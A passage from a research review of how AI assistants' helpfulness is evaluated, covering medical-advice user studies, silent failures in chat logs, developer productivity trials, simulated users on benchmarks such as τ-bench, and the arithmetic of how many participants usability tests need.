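The transcripts show where the correct answers went missing. When people used the models, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of 68.6%. The loss therefore has two steps:

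94.9% → 68.6% → under 34.5%

About 72% of the correct answers remained after the first step (68.6 / 94.9), and at most about half of those remained after the second (34.5 / 68.6). So more were lost after the model had mentioned the right condition than before. If some participants named a condition the model had not mentioned, the second loss was even larger.

Missing information explains part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only some of the necessary facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two people with the headache scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this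 as inconsistency in the model, though the missing detail may explain the different advice. A physician rating the conversation that ended in advice to lie down could have caught this failure by noticing that GPT-4o should have asked how the headache started.

People ignoring good advice doesn't entirely explain the second loss, because much of the advice was wrong. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of them were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A rater who checked whether the right condition appeared in the answer would have passed many conversations that didn't help.

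A user survey would also have been misleading. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the comparison group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they had named fewer relevant conditions. Their confidence in their own answers was more informative, since participants tended to be more confident when they were right.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients. A real patient would care more about the answer, but would not have a sheet of paper listing the symptoms. Going to the right place for care also matters more than naming the illness, and on that measure the assistants made no clear difference. The experiment is strong evidence that the models' knowledge failed to reach these participants, but weaker evidence about how often real patients come to harm.

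### Do newer models ask?

All three models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. It is unclear whether ordinary people now get more of that knowledge out of them. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has completed the closest repeat with real participants, a randomised trial in which laypeople diagnosed common illnesses with either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, but its results do not appear to be public.

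Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested newer models with scripted cases instead of human participants. Each of the four cases begins with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and reveals the danger later. In July 2026 they ran the scripts on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient suspected food poisoning and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. None of the three models had asked at the start about existing illnesses or medicines.

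The models were much better at using facts once they had them. They corrected 8 of 9 dangerous plans that patients mentioned, such as going to sleep instead of getting help. Eight of the 12 first replies also included at least three useful questions, so a patient who read to the end could still have supplied the missing fact. Telling the models to ask before advising eliminated the premature advice, but only one of the three then asked the patient with possible food poisoning about illnesses or medicines. The four cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, and each model ran each case once per condition, so the counts don't estimate how often the problem occurs.

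Small sets of cases can also make a failure rate look more precise than it is. An earlier finding was that a health assistant underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that this figure came from only four cases, each in 16 versions.

Assistants also fail to ask questions in conversations that aren't about medicine. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied logs of people talking to assistants and to each other. They found that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and that early failures to establish a shared understanding predicted later breakdowns.

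### Expert users also accept errors

Knowing the subject gives people only limited protection against relying on a model's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about medical cases with and without a language model. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it.

When the model cited sources, physicians who thought at least one source supported its answer were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, compared with 34% otherwise) but less likely to resist incorrect advice (35%, compared with 92%). The physicians decided for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have said yes because the answer had already convinced them. Even so, making advice more persuasive seems to reduce one unreported failure, in which people ignore good advice, while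 increasing another, in which they accept errors.

A physician who accepts a wrong answer has no reason to rate it badly, so finding these errors takes a second expert.

### Silent failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count failures that users don't react to. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Claude labelled 62,557 (63%) as failures. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user reacted, and in the other 9% the user reacted to one problem but missed another.

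Most of the silent failures fell into three overlapping groups. Some users stopped replying before the assistant had resolved their request, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway. Some got a competent answer to a slightly different question from the one they had asked. Some accepted an error that the assistant had stated confidently.

A model flagged tens of thousands of silent failures by reading text, which is evidence that finding them does not always require an observer. It is less certain that they were failures, because nobody asked the users.

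The 79% also depends heavily on very short conversations. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to react to the answer. These conversations appear to contain most of the silent failures, although Potts and Sudhof conclude that they do not. Users reacted, fully or partly, to 13,189 failures, nearly all of which must be in longer conversations. Half of the failures in longer conversations were silent, so those conversations also contain about 13,200 silent failures. That leaves roughly 36,200 of the 49,368 silent failures, or 73%, in one-message conversations.

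The two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also often disagreed when they read the raw transcripts. Their kappa was 0.46 for silent failures in general and only 0.16 for the walkaway, the most common type. Walkaways are hard to identify because someone who got what they needed and closed the tab leaves the same record as someone who gave up. Agreement rose to 0.83 and 0.81 when the judges read a short report of warning signs instead of the transcript. But three models, including the two judges, had produced the signs in that report, and two judges who read the same report will tend to agree even when it is wrong.

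The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so the 63% is weak evidence about current assistants. Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still silent, but this was inevitable because the test had no second message. The kinds of problem changed too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without asking for a needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original answers, but gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%.

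A developer can still use this method to find conversations worth investigating. To estimate a failure rate from the flags, someone would have to contact a sample of the users soon afterwards and ask whether they got what they needed, much as the MonitrLLM form did.

### Giving up on the assistant

An observer can tell a user who has finished from one who has given up. In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) watched 26 people, mostly students, think aloud while they used ChatGPT to build a web page. Participants had unlimited time and could search the web. Seventeen abandoned ChatGPT because it kept failing to help, and an unhelpful answer multiplied the odds of abandoning it by 11.

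The recordings also show causes of failure that would be hard to infer from the text. Some people skimmed an answer and missed details they needed, so the next exchange went wrong too, even though a rater might find the skimmed answer complete.

The first 26 participants used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When six professional developers repeated the task with GPT-5.1, the model was better at writing some of the code in one go, but Tie and colleagues found the same kinds of breakdown over several steps. People could give up more or less often in daily life than in the study. Participants may have persisted longer because a researcher was watching, or given up sooner because they didn't need the web page. Giving up on the assistant can also be the right decision if a tutorial is quicker.

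### Novices and experts

If developers learn about failures from complaints, they will learn more about some users than others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 by how skilfully the person used the assistant. Their main results come from the about 21,000 conversations left after they excluded two large groups of unusual ones. The last row of the table is derived from the other rows.

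| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Average complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures the user reacted to | 12% | 59% |
| Failures the user did not react to | 86% | 22% |
| Failures with some problems noticed and others missed | 2% | 19% |

The most fluent users ran into more failures, at least partly because they attempted harder tasks. They reacted to a failure and missed none in about 38 out of 100 conversations, compared with 3 for the least fluent users. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore receive far more of them per conversation from the most fluent users, who are a small minority in this collection.

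It is less clear that novices miss more failures. Entirely silent failures occurred in about 21% of the least fluent users' conversations and 14% of the most fluent users'. But including conversations in which the user caught one problem and missed another changes the figures to 21% and 26%. Skilled users catch a larger share of their failures, but on harder tasks they may still miss a similar number.

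The comparison is also partly circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each person's fluency from the conversation itself, and counted repeated refinement as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence. A user who objects to a bad answer is therefore more likely to be labeled fluent, and the objection also makes the failure visible. Somebody who sensibly accepts a good answer may look like a novice. Potts and Sudhof find that fluency still predicts success and visible failure after they account for the task's complexity and the conversation's length. This doesn't remove the circularity, but testing people's skill separately, before looking at their conversations, would remove it.

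### Feeling faster

Someone can finish a task, like the result and still be wrong about whether the assistant helped. The best evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one.

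Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while someone who believed AI had saved 20% would have thought the task needed about 149 minutes without it.

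The programmers had recorded how long each task took, but they could not say how long a task done with the assistant would have taken without it, or the reverse. Answering a survey question such as "did the assistant save you time?" requires this comparison, which people find difficult.

Becker and colleagues needed random assignment to discover that AI slowed programmers down. They also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds, which showed how the programmers divided their time with and without AI. An observer beside one programmer could have timed the waiting and the corrections, but could not have known whether the whole task would have gone faster without AI.

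The slowdown finding is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more). In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially.

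The true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to record the time spent on one task. METR considers the data unreliable for these reasons, but thinks AI probably sped up programmers by early 2026.

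People now report much bigger gains than the experiments measured. In a survey published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Today's agents may account for some of that speedup, but METR doubts it is as large as reported. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains.

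An assistant that slows someone down has failed if they used it to save time, but not necessarily if they wanted the work to be easier. One programmer in the second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. For someone who wants that ease, taking twenty minutes longer may be worth it.

### What each method can detect

Observation tends to miss rare failures and errors that only an expert would recognise, but ratings can catch both. Someone who watches 50 uses has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. An automated judge can read 100,000 conversations, which would include about 100 such failures. But if it wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so people still have to check what it flags.

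The table compares the methods as developers normally use them. The entries are judgments based on the studies described so far, none of which applied all five methods to the same conversations.

| Failure | Human rating | Automated judge | User survey | Think-aloud | Field observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User leaves out an important fact | Can spot a missing question, but not the fact | The same, in many more conversations | Only if it asks about the outcome later | If the person mentions the fact | If the fact is visible or comes up |
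| Plausible answer to the wrong question | If the request makes the purpose clear | Can flag likely cases | Only if the user has noticed | Often, if the person talks about the purpose | Often, when the person tries to use the answer |
| User believes an error that a layperson could check | Usually, if the rater checks | Often | Rarely | If the observer notices | If the observer notices or it causes trouble |
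| User believes an error that only an expert would recognise | Yes, with an expert and enough time | Sometimes | No | Only with an expert observer | Only with an expert observer, or if it causes trouble |
| User misunderstands or doesn't use a right answer | Can only see the risk | Can only see the risk | Rarely | Misunderstandings, but not what happens later | Yes, if the observer is there at the right time |
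| User gives up without complaining | Rarely | Can only guess from how the conversation ends | Only if people who gave up respond | Yes, though being watched may change when | Yes, including people who stop using the assistant |
| Help feels faster than it was | No | No | No, and it may show a saving | No | Only with a comparison without the assistant |
| Failure in one use out of 1,000 | Only in a very large or targeted sample | Can find candidates, with many false alarms | Only with many responses, and if users notice | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

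## Whether simulated users can replace observed ones

Observing people is slow, so many developers test assistants on simulated users, which are language models that play the person asking. Unlike a rater, a simulated user takes part in the conversation, so it can leave out a fact, misread an answer or give up. It is still an open question whether simulated users do these things when a person would.

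### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of this kind. It covers customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). One of the shop tasks goes like this:

1. A language model, originally GPT-4, receives instructions that the agent can't see. It is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".
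2. The agent has the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing its database. It talks to the simulated customer until the customer ends the conversation.
3. A program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent passes only if everything matches.

Nobody has to rate the conversation, because Yao and colleagues rewrote each set of instructions until only one final state of the database could be correct. The check still misses some errors. For example, it would pass an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, even though the shop's rules require it to ask.

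Simulation also makes it easy to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed k times in a row is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs has a pass^2 of 15/45, or 33%. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. It would be hard to measure this with people, since someone who has done a task once is no longer new to it.

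Developers could instead replay a real user's old messages, but a recorded "yes" makes no sense if the new agent asks a different question. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason to simulate users, and describes human role-play as slow, inconsistent and expensive. The simulated customer in τ-bench cost $0.23 per task in 2024. Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured costs between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation in *UserProxyBench*.

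### Comparisons with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. Each participant attempted four of these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

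To compare people with simulated users, the researchers adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users on the same tasks, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. A value of zero means the two rates match at every level.

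The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with simulated users. These averages are close because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated users.

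Chance probably explains some of the first difference. A task that fails five times out of five might succeed on the sixth, so its true success rate with simulated users is probably above zero. Chance explains less of the second difference, since the true rate could be higher or lower than 60%.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
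| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 of them spoke African American English. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American English were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant, but with about 40 people per group, the study could easily have missed a gap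 of several points.

A test with one standard simulated user would have missed the dialect gap. Giving the simulated user an identity doesn't reliably solve this problem. Adding a typical local name and a city lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. In those with simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures and the user alone for 40%. In those with people, the figures were about 24% and 62%. Simulation therefore shows developers fewer cases where a person misunderstands or leaves something out, which still count as helpfulness failures. Some of the human errors may come from the role-play, though, since a participant can misread a card about exchanging a garden hose, while a real customer knows which hose they bought.

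A larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used 451 people in the United States, 31 simulators and all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones.

In one task, an agent asked a person returning an air purifier for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when asked. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained what it didn't know and thanked the agent. It needed three turns, compared with the person's eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o used polite words about three times as often. People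 were also more likely to accuse the agent of something, while GPT-4o was more likely to suggest another approach. These counts are approximate because they come from matching words and phrases.

Simulated users also gave more favorable ratings than people did. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's scores were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% overall. Its ratings of task completion were slightly lower.

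People also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The people may have been wrong in some cases, since a customer may not notice a wrong database entry. But the check can also reject a reasonable solution that its designers didn't foresee, and some τ-bench tasks contain errors.

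The most encouraging result for simulation comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who had three separate groups of people do every task so they could compare people with other people. The calibration error for success rates was 8.1 points between groups of people and 9.6 with GPT-4o as the customer. The GPT-4o error is much lower than in Seshadri and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because Zhou, Sun and colleagues based their difficulty levels on all 31 simulators instead of five runs with one. On an index that also includes conversational style and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 and people scored 92.7. A simulated customer can therefore behave quite unlike a person and still produce a similar success rate.

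### Simulated patients and students

The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical study predicted human results much less accurately. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, using the same scenarios and assistants as the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while fewer than 34.5% of people did.

The simulated patients also varied too little for ten of them to provide much more information than one. Each of the 30 combinations of assistant and scenario had ten simulated patients, and in 26 combinations either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

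Bean and colleagues then tested whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. If a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation meant a 10-point difference for people, the regression slope would be 1. For choosing what to do, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming a condition, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which means there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per assistant, but they give no reason to trust the simulation.

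Telling GPT-4o in the prompt that it had no medical knowledge didn't remove that knowledge, so it could probably still recognise the right condition among an assistant's suggestions when a layperson couldn't. A simulation of the woman with the hospital letter would have the same problem. It probably wouldn't make her mistake of thinking that tea with milk was a clear fluid unless the instructions included that belief.

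Training on real conversations can make simulated users more prone to human mistakes. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two models to answer exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. An untrained simulator greatly overestimated how often people would get the right answer. The researchers then trained it on the conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest:

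| Method of predicting people's accuracy on each question | Correlation, GPT-4o as assistant | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant directly, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator was worse than having no user. Training helped a lot, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than asking the assistant directly. A developer should therefore compare any simulator with asking the assistant directly, which takes far fewer resources.

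### Simulated users who ignore their instructions

A simulated user may also fail to follow its instructions. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated users. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions, according to an automated judge that the researchers checked only on a small sample.

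The most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated customer opened with its name and phone number, although its instructions said to wait until the agent asked. Giving information early barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. Suppose a developer simulates the woman with the passport form and tells the model to mention her flight only if asked. If the model mentions the flight in its first message, an assistant that never asks about travel dates will pass.

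Jain and Sandhu measured how well simulated users followed instructions, not how realistically they behaved. A simulated user could follow its instructions perfectly and still be more patient and articulate than a real customer.

### The case for simulation

Developers often need to know only which of two versions is better. If a simulated user inflates every version's score by 10 points, the better version still scores higher. Simulation also suits regression tests, in which a developer repeats the same tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. One of the more obedient simulated users in Jain and Sandhu's study costs $0.0175 per conversation, or less than $7 for all 375 tasks. But the developer must keep the simulated user the same, because changing it can affect the results more than changing the assistant does.

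Simulated users can also be convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which was not reliably different from guessing. Simulated users may become more useful as developers train them on real conversations. Across 909 conversations in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators' ratings matched real users' ratings better than prompted simulators' ratings did. Using a bigger model may not help much. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 was not much better at imitating particular users than a small untrained model.

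Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulators with 483 human sessions and found that the most natural-sounding ones did not necessarily reproduce people's successes and failures. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, built "digital twins" of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus. The twins usually matched people's decisions about whether to buy anything and gave similar feedback on the design, but only about 2% chose the same product. They might help a designer find a confusing button, but would be a poor guide to whether a particular customer got what they needed.

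A simulated user may also overrate some assistants more than others, in which case its errors do not cancel out. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files and another supplied only prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

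The same researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions and used them to rank nine agents. The best simulator's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the ranking based on real users' reactions, so the two agreed on the order of about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. This is good enough to eliminate weak agents, but risky for choosing between two similar ones. The researchers also used a model to infer the real users' reactions from their messages, so that ranking reflects apparent satisfaction, not outcomes.

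### When a simulator is good enough

Developers can use simulated users to detect large differences between assistants, measure consistency over repeated runs, and check whether a known failure has come back. They still need to study real users to estimate how often an assistant fails in ordinary use and how satisfied people are, to find out whether it serves some groups worse than others, and to discover needs and misunderstandings that nobody has thought to write into the simulated users' instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

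A reasonable standard is that replacing people with simulated users should change the results no more than replacing them with other people. To test this, a developer would have two groups of people and a set of simulated users try several assistants on the same tasks. The best assistant should be the same for the simulated users as for the people, and the simulated users' success rates should be about as close to each group's as the two groups' rates are to each other. This should hold for every population the developer wants to draw conclusions about, on tasks and people not used to build the simulator. GPT-4o comes close on success rates, with a gap of 9.6 points compared with 8.1 between groups of people, but this result covers only one agent and a mostly English-speaking American sample.

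The developer should also check that the test of the simulator can detect faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten, such as changing the user's goal or telling the simulated user to approve broken work. Three existing methods of evaluating simulators each detected only five or six of the ten. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they also designed the faults.

To replace observed users, simulated users would have to run into the same failures, not just succeed equally often. To test this, observers would record the failures people run into on a set of tasks, and the developer would count how many of them recur when simulated users attempt the same tasks. A simulator that matched the overall failure rate but missed the misunderstanding about tea with milk would still be useful for comparing assistants, but it would not show the developer what to fix.

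## How many people to observe, and how far the findings reach

The misunderstanding about tea with milk came from an invented session. To find real misunderstandings, a developer has to decide how many people to observe, and then judge how much can be learned from those few sessions about the assistant's other users.

### The discovery formula

Suppose a failure happens in a share p of sessions, and what happens to one participant doesn't affect the next. One session misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

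P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to 11 studies of office programs, telephone banking and other systems. The average p was 0.31, so five users would reveal 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, of the problems. Nielsen (2000) popularised the result in a web column as the "five users" rule. He recommended several small tests, with a redesign after each, instead of one big test. He suggested testing three or four people of each kind if a product has two kinds of users, and three of each if it has more.

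The original paper is more cautious than the rule. Only five of the 11 studies were user tests. In the other six, evaluators inspected the system without users. The value of p also varied, from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest value came from a test of an office suite with a spreadsheet, a word processor and a filing system. Of the systems studied, the suite is probably the most like an AI assistant because people could do so many things with it. At p = 0.12, five users find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen users of the suite ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user each.

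In Nielsen and Landauer's example of a medium-sized project, the ratio of benefit to cost was highest at four evaluations, but up to 16 were still worth their cost. A test with about five people is therefore good value, but it doesn't find nearly all the problems.

### Rare failures and mixed failures

To have a chance c of seeing a failure, a researcher needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

people, rounded up. The number rises quickly as failures become rarer:

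| Share of sessions with the failure | Chance that 5 people reveal it | Chance that 12 people reveal it | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 31% | 84% | 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2,995 |

A real product has both common and rare failures, and using their average p overestimates how many a small study will reveal. Suppose half of an assistant's failures each happen in 50% of sessions and the other half each happen in 5%. The average is 27.5%, for which the formula predicts that five people would reveal 80% of the failures. They would actually reveal 97% of the common ones and 23% of the rare ones, or 60% overall. It would take 18 people to reach 80%.

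Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but they argued that one average was enough because random processes with different rates add up to another process of the same kind. That is true of the total number of sightings, but repeat sightings add nothing to the list of problems found, and common problems account for most sightings. The chance that n users all miss a problem, (1 − p)^n, is a convex function of p, so its average over a mixture of problems is higher than its value at the average p. The formula therefore overestimates how much a test has found whenever p varies.

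Small studies add a second bias, because researchers can calculate p only from the problems they have found. In *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, Law and Hvannberg had 17 people in four countries test a website for exchanging teaching materials. When calculated only from the problems that the three English speakers ran into, p was 0.40, which would mean that those three had revealed 78% of all the problems. But they had run into only 21 of the 88 problems that the whole group revealed, or 24%.

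Even the 88 were probably not all of them, since 41 had happened to only one person. On average, each participant added 2.4 problems that nobody else had, so an eighteenth would probably have added more. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species, and one of their standard estimates uses the number seen once (f₁) and the number seen twice (f₂):

unseen ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 41² / (2 × 21) ≈ 40

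By this estimate, the study missed at least 40 problems. A developer can do the same calculation after any round of sessions if someone recorded which failures each participant ran into.

### Testing the rule on larger groups

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people using a weekly time sheet, then drew random groups from them to see what a smaller study would have found. According to a review by Fox (2015), *The Science of Usability Testing*, groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, which is what the five-user rule predicts. But the best group found 99% and the worst 55%, and a developer who runs only one group can't tell where in that range it falls. With ten people, the worst group found 80%, and with twenty it found 95%.

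The rule did much worse on shopping websites. Fox describes tests by Spool and Schroeder (2001) of sites that sold music and videos, and Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* evidently gives the details of one of them. Eighteen people bought CDs from their own shopping lists and ran into 247 obstacles. The first five people found 35%, which must mean 35% of the 247, since later participants kept finding new ones. Perfetti's firm estimated that the site had over 600 obstacles in total, in which case the first five people found only about 14%. That estimate is very rough because it goes so far beyond the data, but there is no sign that the firm had found nearly all the obstacles.

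People fill in a time sheet in much the same way, but Perfetti's shoppers each wanted a different product from the music shop, and people use AI assistants in even more varied ways. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* correctly explains that the five-user rule covers problems affecting at least 31% of users on a given set of tasks. The rule doesn't apply if the researcher changes the tasks or the users, or lets people explore.

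If every participant does the same task, its failures will recur and a few people will reveal most of the common ones, but the developer learns nothing about other tasks. If participants bring their own tasks, the sessions are more like ordinary use, but each failure becomes rarer. Fox suggests 5 to 10 people per user group for finding problems and 20 to 30 for measuring things like task times, with more if the system is complex or its users are diverse.

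### When nobody in the sample has the problem

Suppose none of 12 participants misunderstands a medical instruction. The upper limit on the failure rate, at the usual 95% confidence, is the p at which 12 clean sessions would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The failure could still affect more than one person in five. For larger samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of sessions, so it takes about 300 sessions without the failure to rule out a rate above 1%.

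Failures that affect far fewer than 1% of users still matter when an assistant has a lot of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. A failure affecting one in a thousand of them would affect 1.2 million people, but a study with 12 participants would have only about a 1% chance of showing it. A 95% chance would require watching 2,995 people, which would take about 3,700 hours at 75 minutes each, as in Huang and colleagues' study of programmers.

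Researchers can improve these odds without recruiting thousands of people, for example by following each person for longer. If 12 people each keep a diary of 100 uses, a failure that happens in one of every 1,000 uses has a 70% chance (1 − 0.999^1,200) of happening at least once. The chance that it appears in a diary is probably lower, because one person's uses resemble each other and people don't notice every failure.

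Researchers can also recruit the people most likely to have the problem. Suppose one user in a hundred is looking after a sick relative, and a tenth of those carers misread hospital instructions. The problem then affects one user in a thousand, so a study of 12 ordinary users would almost certainly miss it, while a study of 12 carers would have a 72% chance of finding it. However, the developer must first suspect that carers are likely to have the problem.

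### The evaluator effect

The arithmetic so far assumes that researchers notice every failure that happens in front of them. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse recordings of the same four sessions. Together the evaluators listed 93 problems, of which 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on only one. When each evaluator chose the ten most severe problems, no problem was in all four top tens.

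Evaluators agree more about severe problems, but not completely. In a second report on the same experiment, *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), 41% of the severe problems were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one.

The usual measure is any-two agreement, which divides the number of problems on both evaluators' lists by the number on either list:

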